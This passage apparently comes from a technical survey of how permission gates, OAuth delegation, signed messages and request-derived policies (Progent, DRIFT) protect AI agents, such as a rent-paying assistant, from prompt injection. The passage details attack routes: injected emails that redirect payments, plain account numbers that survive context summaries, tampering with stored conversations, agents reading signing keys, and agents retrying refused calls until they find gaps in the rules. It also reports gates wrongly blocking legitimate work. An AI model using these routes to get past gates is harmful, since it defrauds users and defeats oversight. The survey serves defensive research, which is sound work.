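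They argue that compromising one variable does not defeat the gate, but whether this is true depends on the attack. In the case of the email that redirects the rent, the payment tool is in scope, the task's ceiling is high enough for a payment, and paying a fraudster is no more drastic than paying the landlord. Unless the tool's author has rated unknown payees as riskier, only the clearance service can stop the payment.

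KAIJU also hides refusals from the model, so a blocked call looks like an ordinary failure. This makes it harder for an attacker to probe the rules through the model. However, when a step fails, KAIJU retries it with different arguments or another tool, so a refused payment may come back in a new form. The gate checks each new attempt, but the agent may end up searching for gaps in the rules without anyone asking it to.

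Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion, and report no attacks on the gate. They acknowledge that nobody has formally verified its safety properties.

### Where the gate can sit

| Position | What it stops | What can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Forbidden calls in the model's output | Code the agent runs that can alter the gate or read its keys |
| On another host | A compromised agent program that tries to rewrite the rules | Calls that never reach the gate, such as those of some built-in tools |
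| At the sink | Any request to that service without a valid grant, whatever route it took | The same effect through another service |
| In protected hardware | Other software on the machine that tries to change the check or copy its keys | Bad rules, and changes by people with update or recovery powers |

Moving the gate closer to the sink closes off more routes, but the sink has less information. The bank can see the account number and the amount, but not that the number came from a stranger's email, which the harness can see. There is a good case for making a decision near the agent and checking again at the bank.

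*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes a hardware-based version of this arrangement. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which expires in March 2027 and discloses pending patent applications on some of the concepts.

In this design, a protected environment, such as a secure enclave in a processor, checks the proposed action and issues the authority to perform it. The sink checks the action again immediately before it takes effect. A stolen copy of the authority is useless by itself, because the sink also requires proof that the sender holds a separate key. For payments, the sink could be the software that signs the transaction, the payment network or the settlement system.

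Das counts a checkpoint, such as a firewall or safety filter, as a sink only if the action cannot be completed without it. The designer also has to look for other paths to the same result. If the gate blocks a payment call, for example, the agent may still be able to pay through the bank's website in a browser.

The reference software is an ordinary Python program with test keys, and it passed all 58 of its own tests. In one test, the interface that runs shell commands rejects an authority meant for the tool dispatcher. The tests cover the protocol's logic but provide no evidence about the hardware protection, which is the distinctive part of the proposal.

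### Delay, lost usefulness and meaning

Automated gates added little delay in their developers' own tests. On a single workstation, Faramesh took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach a decision, and 95% of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. He and Yu's system, which uses several evaluators, averaged 58.3 milliseconds, and 99% of decisions took no more than 171.3. Guerin and Guerin put their gate's overhead below a millisecond, while an agent in their tests took 3.6 seconds on average to handle the simplest queries. The tests used different tasks and machines, but a gate would have to be far slower than any of these before a tenant paying her rent noticed the delay. He and Yu left human review out of their comparison because it takes minutes.

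There is much less evidence on how often a gate blocks legitimate work. He and Yu's workload included 7,600 acceptable requests, but they do not report how often these were wrongly refused. Guerin and Guerin compared two ways of running an agent, but both used the same gate, so the comparison cannot be used to measure the gate's effect on legitimate work. The best evidence comes from the small test of CapScope described earlier, in which the stricter permissions prevented at most four of 75 repairs.

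Some examples suggest that the loss could be larger elsewhere. In an example from Guerin and Guerin, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file. The gate refuses this harmless request because the task has an intent level of 1 and deletion has an impact of 2. EBL-Core requires the policy version at redemption to match the version at approval exactly, so if the operator corrects an unrelated rule in between, the tenant's payment needs a new decision.

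The hardest objection is that rules about tools, accounts and amounts do not capture meaning. If the tenant saves the fraudster's account as her landlord's, every check will pass. The designers mostly concede this limitation. Fatmi puts the correctness of the user's intent outside Faramesh's scope, arguing that interpretation would undermine its guarantee of consistent decisions. Wu and colleagues say that their system can detect a later change of recipient, but not an earlier step's choice of the wrong one.

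Rules can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Ten payments of $500 may each satisfy a $1,000 limit. Das suggests keeping running totals and withholding further authority once they exceed a set amount. This works for money but less well for a series of emails that gradually reveals a secret.

For cases like these, a second model can review the content, provided its verdict can only block an action. This is safe for permission because, as the set relation in EBL-Core shows, an extra condition joined by "and" can remove actions from the permitted set but never add any. EBL-Core does not allow a model to run unseen inside the decision, so the reviewer would have to deliver its verdict beforehand, as recorded evidence. An attacker who fooled the reviewer would still have to get past the limit and the list of saved payees.

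## Permission from the user's identity

The payment record in the previous section named the tenant as the requester, and the gate treated that as a fact, so something outside the model has to establish that she made the request. Usually, a service authenticates a person and lets the action rely on her permissions. The bank allows the tenant to pay her landlord, so it may also allow a program acting for her to do so. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in to websites, describes two checks that this requires. The service must recognise the agent's software, and it must authenticate the user and record which permissions she means to give the agent.

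### Acting as the user or on her behalf

The simplest arrangement is impersonation. The tenant gives the assistant her bank password, or lets it work in a browser where she has already logged in. The bank's log records any payment as hers, so if the money goes to the wrong place, nobody can tell from the log whether she or the assistant sent it. The assistant can also do anything else she can do at the bank, such as change her contact details. Impersonation persists partly because it works with almost any website and the bank doesn't have to change anything.

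With delegation, the agent has an identity of its own and presents evidence that the tenant has lent it some of her rights. The usual technology is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to her account at another service without revealing her password. A 2020 extension called Token Exchange covers the case where one party acts for another. The program sends a token for the user and a token for itself to an authorisation server, the component that issues tokens. The server returns a new token that identifies both:

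```
issuer:    the bank's authorisation server
audience:  the bank's payment service
sub:       tenant
act:       rent assistant
scope:     payments
expires:   1 October 2026, 14:07 UTC
```

The subject field, `sub`, identifies the person whose rights are being used, and the actor field, `act`, identifies the program using them. An impersonation token has the tenant as its subject and no actor. When a token has both fields, the bank can log who delegated the authority and which program used it, and it can apply stricter rules to the assistant than to the tenant.

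The scope in this token is still crude, since `payments` covers every payment. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for something more specific. For the rent, the request might contain:

```
authorization_details:
  type:       payment_initiation
  amount:     500.00 USD
  creditor:   landlord, ending 2093
  reference:  rent, October 2026
```

The authorisation server can show these details to the tenant before it issues a token, and the bank can refuse a payment that doesn't match them. Each service defines the fields it accepts, so this works only if the bank supports it. As with the canonical action, the account number should come from the tenant's saved payees, because she might not notice a wrong number on the consent screen.

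*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes building on OAuth so that any service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the permissions it needs. The user would issue a signed credential that identifies her and the agent and lists the agent's permissions and their limits.

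One of their examples is an agent that buys a flight. The user could put her card number and a budget in the prompt, but the budget would hold only if the model followed it. They prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. In another example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the record, but the agent can only read text and misses a specialist's video assessment. A credential that listed this limitation would let the portal request a human review.

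By October 2025, South judged that existing OAuth tools worked well when an agent used several services inside one organisation while its user was present. They worked less well when the agent crossed organisations, kept running for hours after the user had left, or served several people at once. No popular protocol supported agents shared by several people. Two flatmates who use one assistant in a group chat may have different rights over the same bank account, but a token with a single subject can identify only one of them.

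### How agent tools use OAuth

The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, originally had no authentication. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out its current rules, which date from July. Suppose the bank offers its payment tool through a server that follows them. The harness's first request carries no token, so the server refuses it and replies with directions to the authorisation server. The harness opens the tenant's browser there, and she logs in and approves the access. The harness then receives a token and attaches it to every later request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the authorisation server establishes who the user is and what she has granted. The tool's server still checks the token and applies its own policy.

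The harness must name the server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A bank's server would therefore reject a token issued for the mailbox. According to the security page of the Model Context Protocol (2026), this binding depends on the authorisation server supporting it.

An agent can start with few permissions and ask for more. If the assistant has a token for reading balances and tries to make a payment, the server's refusal includes the missing scope. The harness should then ask for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. This saves the user from approving the same things repeatedly, but the agent's token tends to gain scopes as it works. A hostile email can also trigger this process, because the harness responds to a refused call in the same way whatever led the model to make it, and the tenant's consent screen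 is then the main protection.

The specification leaves large gaps. Authorisation is optional, and the rules apply only to servers reached over the web. A server running on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program. An agent that can run commands under the same account may be able to read those credentials. The rules also cover only the connection between the harness and the tool's server. When that server calls another service, such as a payment company, it must not pass the token on. In 2025, South found that servers often relied on custom arrangements for these calls.

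### Grants from an employer

In a company, the person who uses an agent often doesn't decide what the agent may access. Ordinary OAuth handles this badly because employees connect each application themselves. These connections are not visible to the company's identity provider, the service that logs employees in (Parecki, *ID JWT Authz Grant*, 2026). *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a way, informally called Cross App Access, to route the decision through the identity provider.

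The employee logs in once and doesn't see a consent screen for each tool. The identity provider checks the company's policy and gives the harness a signed statement about who she is. The harness exchanges this statement for an access token at the tool's authorisation server. The underlying specification is still an IETF draft, intended to become a standard, and the May version expires in November 2026.

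Companies are already using the design. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) declared its version of the design stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic had added it to Claude. The announcement also listed seven tool providers, including Asana, Figma, Linear and Atlassian, though Atlassian described the feature as a private beta. Atlassian still issues its own limited tokens after checking the identity provider's statement.

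Central authorization gives a security team one place to set policy and one record of who received access. It also prevents an employee from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But the administrator has approved only the connection, and the employee may never have asked for any particular action. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes connectors that are ready the first time an employee opens Claude. An agent that starts out connected to every tool the employee's role allows has more ambient authority than one the employee connected to a single tool, so a successful prompt injection can reach more tools.

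### Tying each tool call to a signed message

An OAuth token may remain valid for hours, during which the agent reads text from many people. Kodathala wants evidence of identity that is closer to the action. His gateway, aiAuthZ, runs on a separate computer from the agent and requires a signature on every message from the user. When the tenant asks for the rent payment, her software signs five fields:

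```
user:       tenant
session:    s-204
content:    hash of "Pay my landlord the $500 rent"
nonce:      a random value, used once
timestamp:  1 October 2026, 14:01:30 UTC
```

The signature is an HMAC, a code computed from the fields and a secret key that the tenant and the gateway both hold. Someone who knows the user's name and writing style but lacks the key can't produce a valid code.

The gateway first checks that the timestamp falls within a window, 300 seconds by default. It then recomputes the code and compares it with the one in the message. Finally, it checks the nonce against a store of those it has already received, and adds it if it is new. A copied message fails the nonce check if it arrives within the window and the timestamp check if it arrives later. If the gateway runs on several machines, they must share one store, or an attacker could send the copy to a machine that hasn't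 received the original.

The first verified message ties the session to the tenant, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Each new message from the tenant becomes the session's active message for a limited time. When the model writes a tool call, the harness must send it to the gateway with the identifiers of the session and the active message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies her permissions, so it doesn't rely on the harness to identify the user. It checks whether her role may use the tool, then whether the recipient, file or web address is acceptable, and then how often she has used the tool recently.

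Requiring the user's signature would have removed the source of the mistake in case 8 of *Agents of Chaos*, where a researcher took over an agent by copying the display name of its owner, Chris. The researcher had no key for Chris's account. The editable rulebook in case 10 would also have carried no authority, because having an agent read a web page doesn't count as signing a message.

The signature covers a hash of the tenant's words, but the gateway doesn't compare those words with the tool call. She might sign "What did my landlord say about the boiler?" and the model, misled by an email, might respond with a payment call. That call would carry a valid message identifier from the right person, so only the rules about tools and payees could stop it.

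### What the tests of aiAuthZ measured

All the tests come from Kodathala's single-author preprint. He ran eight attacks five times each at different settings, and counted a model as refusing an attack only if it never attempted the dangerous call in those five runs. Among the 14 models that faced all eight attacks, refusal rates ranged from 38% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 100% for Claude Fable 5. The fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, faced only four attacks and refused one. Price was a poor predictor of refusal, since the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused half of the attacks.

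With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, so residual attack success was 0% for every model. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the tests identified the caller to the gateway as someone other than the owner, and the gateway's policy denied those tools to everyone except the owner. Kodathala accepts that the refusals follow immediately from the policy. He is more interested in the finding that the outcome no longer depended on the choice of model.

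A comparison on nine reconstructed cases better shows what identity contributes. The full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, because in the other five an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, such as the command line. A version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. Kodathala rebuilt the logic of two competing designs rather than running their code. He also didn't compare the gateway with defences that run inside the agent's own process, so the tests don't show how much safety comes from running the gateway on another computer.

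He counts seven cases as identity or authorisation failures (cases 2, 3 and 7 to 11), which differs from what the descriptions in *Agents of Chaos* would suggest. He leaves out case 1, which he describes as an owner's destructive action, although Shapira and colleagues report that the request came from a non-owner.

The banking tests in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, are closest to the rent example. Kodathala ran 20 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction on each of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. No attack fully succeeded, even without a defence. The models still made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. Two attacks succeeded on Gemini with spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text for the model.

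A list of known payees, not the user's identity, caused those seven refusals. The user and the injected instruction acted through the same account, so the gateway identified the correct user each time. Any gate with the same list would have worked as well. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced each model's success on tasks without an attack from 100% to 80%. That drop implies there were only about five such tasks, too few to show much about how often a real customer would have this problem.

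Kodathala also tried aiAuthZ with two harnesses whose built-in command, file and web tools were left on. The model used them and never called the gateway. He offers a program that checks the configuration for such overlaps, a network setup in which the agent can reach the outside only through the gateway, and a broker that keeps passwords off the agent's computer. Each works only if the operator installs it.

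The gateway also issues a QR code as a receipt for each accepted message. On average, 94% of receipts could still be verified after treatment such as compression or a screenshot, and none of 25 attempts to forge one with the wrong key succeeded. But the receipt covers only the user, the message and a hash of its content, not the tool call, so it can show that the tenant sent a request but not that she approved a particular payment. Even that evidence depends on trusting the gateway's operator, who holds the same key as the tenant and could have produced the receipt without her.

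### When the agent can pass for the user

The AgentDojo result points to the main limit of identity-based permission. If a hostile email caused a payment, even a perfect login system would correctly attribute the payment to the tenant's assistant during the tenant's session.

Agents that operate a web browser make this problem worse because, as South notes, they work through the same screens as a person and bypass the controls that services place on requests from software. Inside the tenant's logged-in session, the assistant clicks the same buttons as she does and the browser attaches the same proof of login to each request, so the bank receives the same signals as it would from her. If a rule requires her to click "confirm" before any payment, the agent can click it. Confirmation on a separate device that the agent can't control would help, because she would be approving one specific action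 and the approval wouldn't rely on the session.

The Web Bot Auth proposal would have agents sign their web requests so that sites could recognise them. This would help honest agent companies whose products websites now block as bots. But the signature identifies the company that runs the agent and doesn't establish what the user permitted. The scheme also relies on agents to cooperate, since an agent that leaves out the signature while using the tenant's browser still looks like the tenant to the site.

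Signed messages have a similar problem if the agent can use the signing key. aiAuthZ assumes that each user receives a key through a separate channel and that the key stays secret. If the tenant's key is in a file on her laptop that the agent can read, the agent can sign a message in her name, and the gateway would accept it because the code would be valid. An agent that can't read the key might still get a message signed by typing it into the signing program.

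Group chats add another difficulty because services such as Discord don't attach signatures of this kind. Somebody has to build a connection that signs on each user's behalf. That connection would hold every user's keys, and it would have to rely on the chat service to identify each user.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

The rent payment may pass through a main agent, a helper and a tool's server before it reaches the bank. Each may hold its own credentials, and authority can grow if one uses a broad credential to serve a narrow request. For example, a tool's server that can't pass on the tenant's token may pay with a master credential that works for every customer.

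The actor field doesn't prevent this. Token Exchange can nest earlier actors inside the current one, which records who passed the request on, but the standard bars services from using those earlier entries to decide access. South describes two ways to reduce permissions at each step. An agent can ask the authorisation server for a weaker token before it starts a helper, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add restrictions to a token without contacting anyone, but the user then can't immediately cancel tokens already passed down the chain.

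Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the rule a formal statement. Write *Priv(p)* for everything a person *p* may do, as a set of pairs of an operation and a resource. When she starts a task, she selects a subset of these permissions, *C₀ ⊆ Priv(p)*. Each later step *i* carries a set *Cᵢ*, and the rule is that

*Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ*

Applying this at every step gives *Cₙ ⊆ C₀*, so the last program in the chain can't hold a permission that was missing at the start. For the rent, *C₀* might contain permission to read the landlord's messages and permission to pay the landlord's account. The main agent gives its mailbox helper only the permission to read. If the helper then reads an email with an instruction to make a payment, the helper has no permission to pay, and no program further down the chain can regain that permission.

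Gallo also requires each step to prove that it continues the step before it, because a program may hold other permissions unrelated to the request. Suppose the company behind the assistant keeps a token for paying its own suppliers, which can send money to any account. An injected email leads the model to propose paying a fraudster, and the harness uses the company's token. If the bank checks only whether the token covers the payment, it must treat this request the same as one the company itself wanted to make, because the two differ only in what caused them.

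Gallo concludes from this that no system can judge requests purely by the permissions a caller holds, let callers hold permissions of their own, and also rule out confused deputies. He considers it impractical to ban programs from having their own permissions, so he would have the decision consider the request's history. Familiar measures such as nonces, or tokens that work at only one service, already do this to a small extent. The rule still allows ordinary delegation, because *C₀* covers what the user may cause as well as what she may do directly. A payment company can therefore move her rent through accounts that she can't access.

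*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, September 2026) extends the argument. Gallo argues that two requests from the same agent, with the same key and token, can deserve different answers because only one began with permission for the action. He also limits which kinds of program may carry a request forward, and later steps may tighten this limit but not relax it. Gallo wrote both papers, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

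The proofs are short and follow closely from the definitions. They are useful because they identify what information a gate needs, and they assume that nobody can forge the link between steps. The first paper lets the surrounding system decide whether an action belongs to the user's request or to the program's own business. That is a serious gap for agents, because a manipulated program could describe the fraudster's payment as its own business and use its own token.

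The guarantee also depends on how narrowly *C₀* is set. If the assistant receives everything in *Priv(p)* when the tenant logs in, it can obey the rule at every later step and still pay the fraudster. The tenant's identity determines *Priv(p)*, but choosing the few permissions needed for this month's rent requires information about what she asked for.

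## Permission derived from the user's request

When the tenant types "pay my landlord the $500 rent", she implicitly rules out nearly everything else the assistant could do with her accounts. Some systems turn a request like this into a list of permitted actions before any tool runs, and the harness then checks each tool call against the list. CapScope, described earlier, does this for coding agents, and Progent and DRIFT do it for agents that handle email, banking and travel.

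As in CapScope, a separate model call writes the list before the agent opens the mailbox. Here, the model works from the request and the tool descriptions. It may still misread the request, but a fraudster's email cannot influence that mistake.

### Progent: rules about tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express permission as rules about tools and their arguments. For the request "Pay the $500 rent to my landlord's account, ending 2093", the list might contain a single rule:

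```
allow send_payment when account = "ending 2093" and amount = 500
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. If an email leads the agent to try to pay a different account, the call matches no rule, so Progent returns an error and the agent can carry on with the original task.

Requests are often vaguer than this. If the tenant types only "pay my rent", the model knows neither the account nor the amount. It could leave both open, which would permit a payment to anyone. Or it could start with permission to look things up and propose changes as the agent learns more:

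| Policy | What it permits | How the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| *P₁* | Reading the saved payees and the lease | Written from the request |
| *P₂* | The same, plus a payment of any amount to the account ending 2093 | Needs approval, because it adds a permission |
| *P₃* | The same, with the payment fixed at $500 | Automatic, because it only removes permissions |

The model proposes these changes after reading the results of tool calls, so a hostile email can influence them. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Write *A(P)* for the set of calls that policy *P* permits. Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

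*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

If the new policy permits a call that the old one did not, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. A model misled by the email can therefore request more permission but can't grant it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

### DRIFT: an expected sequence of calls

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, also predict the order of the calls. A planning model turns the request into the shortest sequence that would complete the task, with a checklist for the arguments. For the rent, the plan might be:

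```
sequence:   get_saved_payees, then send_payment
checklist:  send_payment
              amount:   500
              account:  from the result of get_saved_payees
```

The checklist can specify the source of a value that is still unknown. As with the canonical action, the account should come from the saved payees, not the mailbox.

Some tasks need a step that the planner didn't expect. DRIFT lets the agent make unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact somebody, another model compares the sequence of calls with the user's request and judges whether the call serves it. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user. A separate component deletes from tool results any instructions that conflict with the user's request.

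Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The fixed plan cut successful attacks from 30.7% to 2.1%, but also cut completed tasks from 63.6% to 43.2%. Allowing unplanned calls raised completion to 58.5% and successful attacks to 5.4%. Deleting injected instructions then reduced successful attacks to 1.4%, with completion at 57.3%. DRIFT recovers most of the lost task completion by letting a model's judgment expand the set of permitted actions. Progent also allows this if its operator chooses to approve every expansion automatically.

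### Attacks stopped and work lost

Both teams used the AgentDojo benchmark, whose attacks are fixed text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces these with adaptive attacks, in which a model rewrites the planted text over six rounds using only each version's success rate as feedback. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on more open-ended tasks in shopping, software and daily life.

| Measure | Progent | DRIFT |
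|---|---|---|
| Successful fixed attacks on GPT-4o, before and after, in the developers' tests | 39.9% to 1.0% | 51.7% to 1.7% |
| Successful adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini (Ma and colleagues) | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Drop in completed tasks with no attack (Ma and colleagues) | Up to 7 points | 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Open-ended tasks completed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no attack (*AgentDyn*) | 13% | 33% |

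Progent's 1.0% comes from a test in which the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing. Even without updates, the initial list had reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the user's request. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

Adaptive attacks raised DRIFT's failure rate on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's reliance on models that make judgements during the task, because an attacker can learn to fool those models. Two of DRIFT's authors also worked on *AutoDojo*, so the test wasn't fully independent, but they had no obvious reason to make DRIFT look worse.

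The amount of lost work is less certain. Li and colleagues found that DRIFT caused no loss on banking, messaging and travel tasks with GPT-4o-mini, but Ma and colleagues found an 18-point loss with the same model on the same three groups of tasks. The difference may come from how each team ran the agent.

Open-ended requests are the hardest case. "Do everything on my to-do list" names no action, so Progent and DRIFT often permit little beyond reading. These limits protect the user, and attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time even on these requests, but they also block work the user wanted done. Some of the low completion rates on *AgentDyn* reflect task difficulty, and newer models might write better permission lists.

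### When a summary takes the user's place

Progent and DRIFT both assume that text attributed to the user was written by the user. This may stop being true in a long conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier messages and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction.

Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. They found the same behaviour in the code of eight other harnesses. A system that takes the latest user message as the request would therefore read the summary instead of the user's words.

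In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering a question about spending doesn't require one. After the agent's context is compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then uses the summary to write a new policy, in which the only permitted payment is the one to the attacker.

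The position of the summary causes the problem. When Fei and colleagues put summaries in a user message, 16 of 30 new policies named the attacker's account. When they supplied the same summaries as tool results, none of 28 did. In a separate test of 100 combinations of task and attack, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent running, compared with 33 with no defence.

These experiments used a modified Progent. The original writes its initial policy once per session, so a later summary would not replace that policy. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because agents with a fixed policy completed the second of two tasks in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new one. Claude Code and Codex also don't run Progent. The results therefore show a weakness in a design that developers might reasonably build, but not a successful attack on either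 product.

### Why a plain account number gets through

Another experiment closely resembles the rent example. The user gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as plain information. The harness then compacts the conversation, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Fei and colleagues derived policies from the summaries and, separately, from the user's own messages. When GPT-4o wrote the policies, 290 of the 320 based on summaries (91%) permitted a payment to the attacker's account. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, 189 of 320 (59%) did. With either model, none of the policies based on the user's own messages permitted it. The summaries had listed the attacker's account alongside the landlord's, and the policy writer treated both as hers.

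The attack works better without an instruction. When the notice contained an explicit command, every summary that kept the attacker's account flagged it as suspicious, and no resulting policy allowed the rent payment to go there. When the notice contained only the account number, 30 of 319 summaries flagged it. The summariser can detect a command addressed to an AI agent because it looks out of place in a landlord's notice, but an account number is expected there, so a forged notice can look exactly like a real one.

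### A limit on judging by text alone

Fei and colleagues prove that this problem limits every text-only system, meaning one whose input doesn't identify who wrote each part except through the words themselves. Let *t* be everything the system reads, including one record that contains an account number. Write *P_L* for the probability distribution of *t* when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P_A* for its distribution when an attacker did. A system *π* permits payment to the account in the record with probability *p_L(π)* in the legitimate case and *p_A(π)* in the forged case. The theorem is that

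*p_L(π) − p_A(π) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)*

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In words, a system can favour legitimate records over forged ones only to the extent that their text differs.

Suppose the distance is 0.1. Given equal numbers of real and forged notices, even the best possible test would sort only 55% of them correctly. If the system permits payment for 95% of real notices, it must also permit payment for at least 85% of forged ones (0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85). It would have to refuse at least 85% of real notices to limit payment to 5% of forged ones.

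To prove the limit, let *g(t)* be the probability that the system permits the payment after reading *t*. The system has no other information, so *g(t)* does not depend on who wrote the record. Therefore *p_L* is the average of *g* over legitimate texts, and *p_A* is its average over forged ones. Since *g* lies between 0 and 1, the averages differ most when *g* is 1 for every text that is more likely under *P_L* and 0 for all others. That largest difference is the total variation distance. A system that followed this rule exactly would reach the limit, so no tighter limit is possible, but building it would require knowing both distributions.

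The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of total variation distance. Its practical importance depends on how small an attacker can make that distance. If the attacker copies the format of a real notice and chooses a plausible account number, the distance may be close to zero. A better summariser or a more careful policy writer can't help in that case, because both work from the same text.

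A system could still reject every account number that comes from a document. That would be right for this tenant, who has already given her landlord's account number, but the system would have to identify which of the two numbers came from her, and the summary no longer reliably shows this.

### Carrying the user's words past the summary

Fei and colleagues tried two simpler repairs before choosing their own. First, they told the summariser to leave out account numbers. The policies still permitted the attacker's payment in 41% of banking cases, because many did not restrict the recipient. They also tried moving the summary out of the user's position and writing the policy from her latest message alone. But "pay this month's rent" doesn't name an account, and in the rent experiment none of the policies written this way restricted the recipient.

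Their own repair, the witnessed-request gate, gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy writer receives the user's messages word for word. The gate works in three steps:

1. When a user message arrives, the harness computes a code from its text, its number in the session and a secret key. This code, called a witness, is similar to the message signatures in aiAuthZ.
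2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the user's messages unchanged and computes another code over the whole list, in order.
3. Before the policy writer runs, the gate checks every code and compares the list with the harness's own count of messages.

If any check fails, the gate fails closed by installing an empty policy, which permits no tool calls. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but can't add a permission. Each of the three checks prevents a different attack:

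| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| A witness on each message | Someone inserts a forged message from the tenant, "Pay the account ending 7719" |
| A code over the ordered list | Someone swaps "Use the old account" with her later correction, "Use the new account" |
| A count of the messages | Someone leaves out her last message, "Cancel the rent payment" |

These attacks require altering the stored conversation, which an agent may be able to do if the harness saves the session in a file the agent can edit. OpenAI's filter for the model that reviews Codex's actions is simpler and relies on labels to separate summaries from the user's messages. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this filter, which gave the policy writer the same text as the gate did in all 40 test episodes. However, it accepted old messages that an attacker had copied into an editable file. The gate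 let through no forged or replayed messages in 608 trials of eight kinds of attack.

The 40 episodes came from AgentDojo, each with an attack in progress:

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
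| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The gate stopped every attack while the agent was reading a summary. One attack got past it when the agent read only the user's messages, but that attack had also succeeded without compaction. In these episodes, the gate did little better than the simpler repair of using only the latest message, with 19 completed tasks against 18. Its advantage is clearer in the rent experiment. An agent acting on policies derived from summaries paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes. Under the gate's policies, it tried to pay the attacker 34 times and failed each time.

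The checks take less than half a millisecond per request. The gate is safe only if the agent can't reach its keys and counters, which is harder to ensure when the agent can run code on the same machine. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions and haven't yet built it into a working product.

The gate also can't help with values that the user leaves a document to supply. Suppose the tenant asks the assistant to find the account number in her mailbox. Her request is genuine and its witness is valid whether the email came from the landlord or a fraudster. Neither email carries a witness of its own, so the limit on text-only systems still applies. Labels that track where data came from could show that the number came from the mailbox, but not who wrote the email. The system needs evidence about the source, such as a signature from the landlord or a payee list from a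 bank tool that the operator has chosen to trust. The payee list works only for landlords the tenant has already saved, so it can't confirm a new landlord's emailed details.

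## Permission from system context

System context means facts that the harness, the software around the model, establishes for itself. For example, the harness can label an account number as coming from the mailbox because it ran the search.

| Fact | How it enters a decision | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Where data came from | The payment tool accepts account numbers from saved payees but not from email | Anyone who can put text into a source the operator trusts |
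| What the agent has already done | After reading bank statements, the assistant may not email strangers | An agent that can edit the log or act by a route the log misses |
| The policy in force | The gate applies version 17 of the rules | An administrator, or an agent with access to the settings |
| The environment | A fraud alert suspends payments to new payees | Whoever controls the service that sends alerts |
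| Spending so far | The gate adds each payment to a monthly total | An agent that reports its own total |

For each fact, the designer should ask whether the agent, or text it has read, can change it. If the agent keeps the monthly total in its own notes, an attacker can use an email to make it reset the total to zero. If the bank supplies the total, the email can't change it. A fact that passes this test can still be wrong, for example because an administrator made a mistake.

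### Labels that follow the data

The most developed use of system context is information-flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a version with two labels, trusted (*T*) and untrusted (*U*). Data made from several ingredients takes the join of their labels, written ⊔:

*T ⊔ T = T*,  *T ⊔ U = U*

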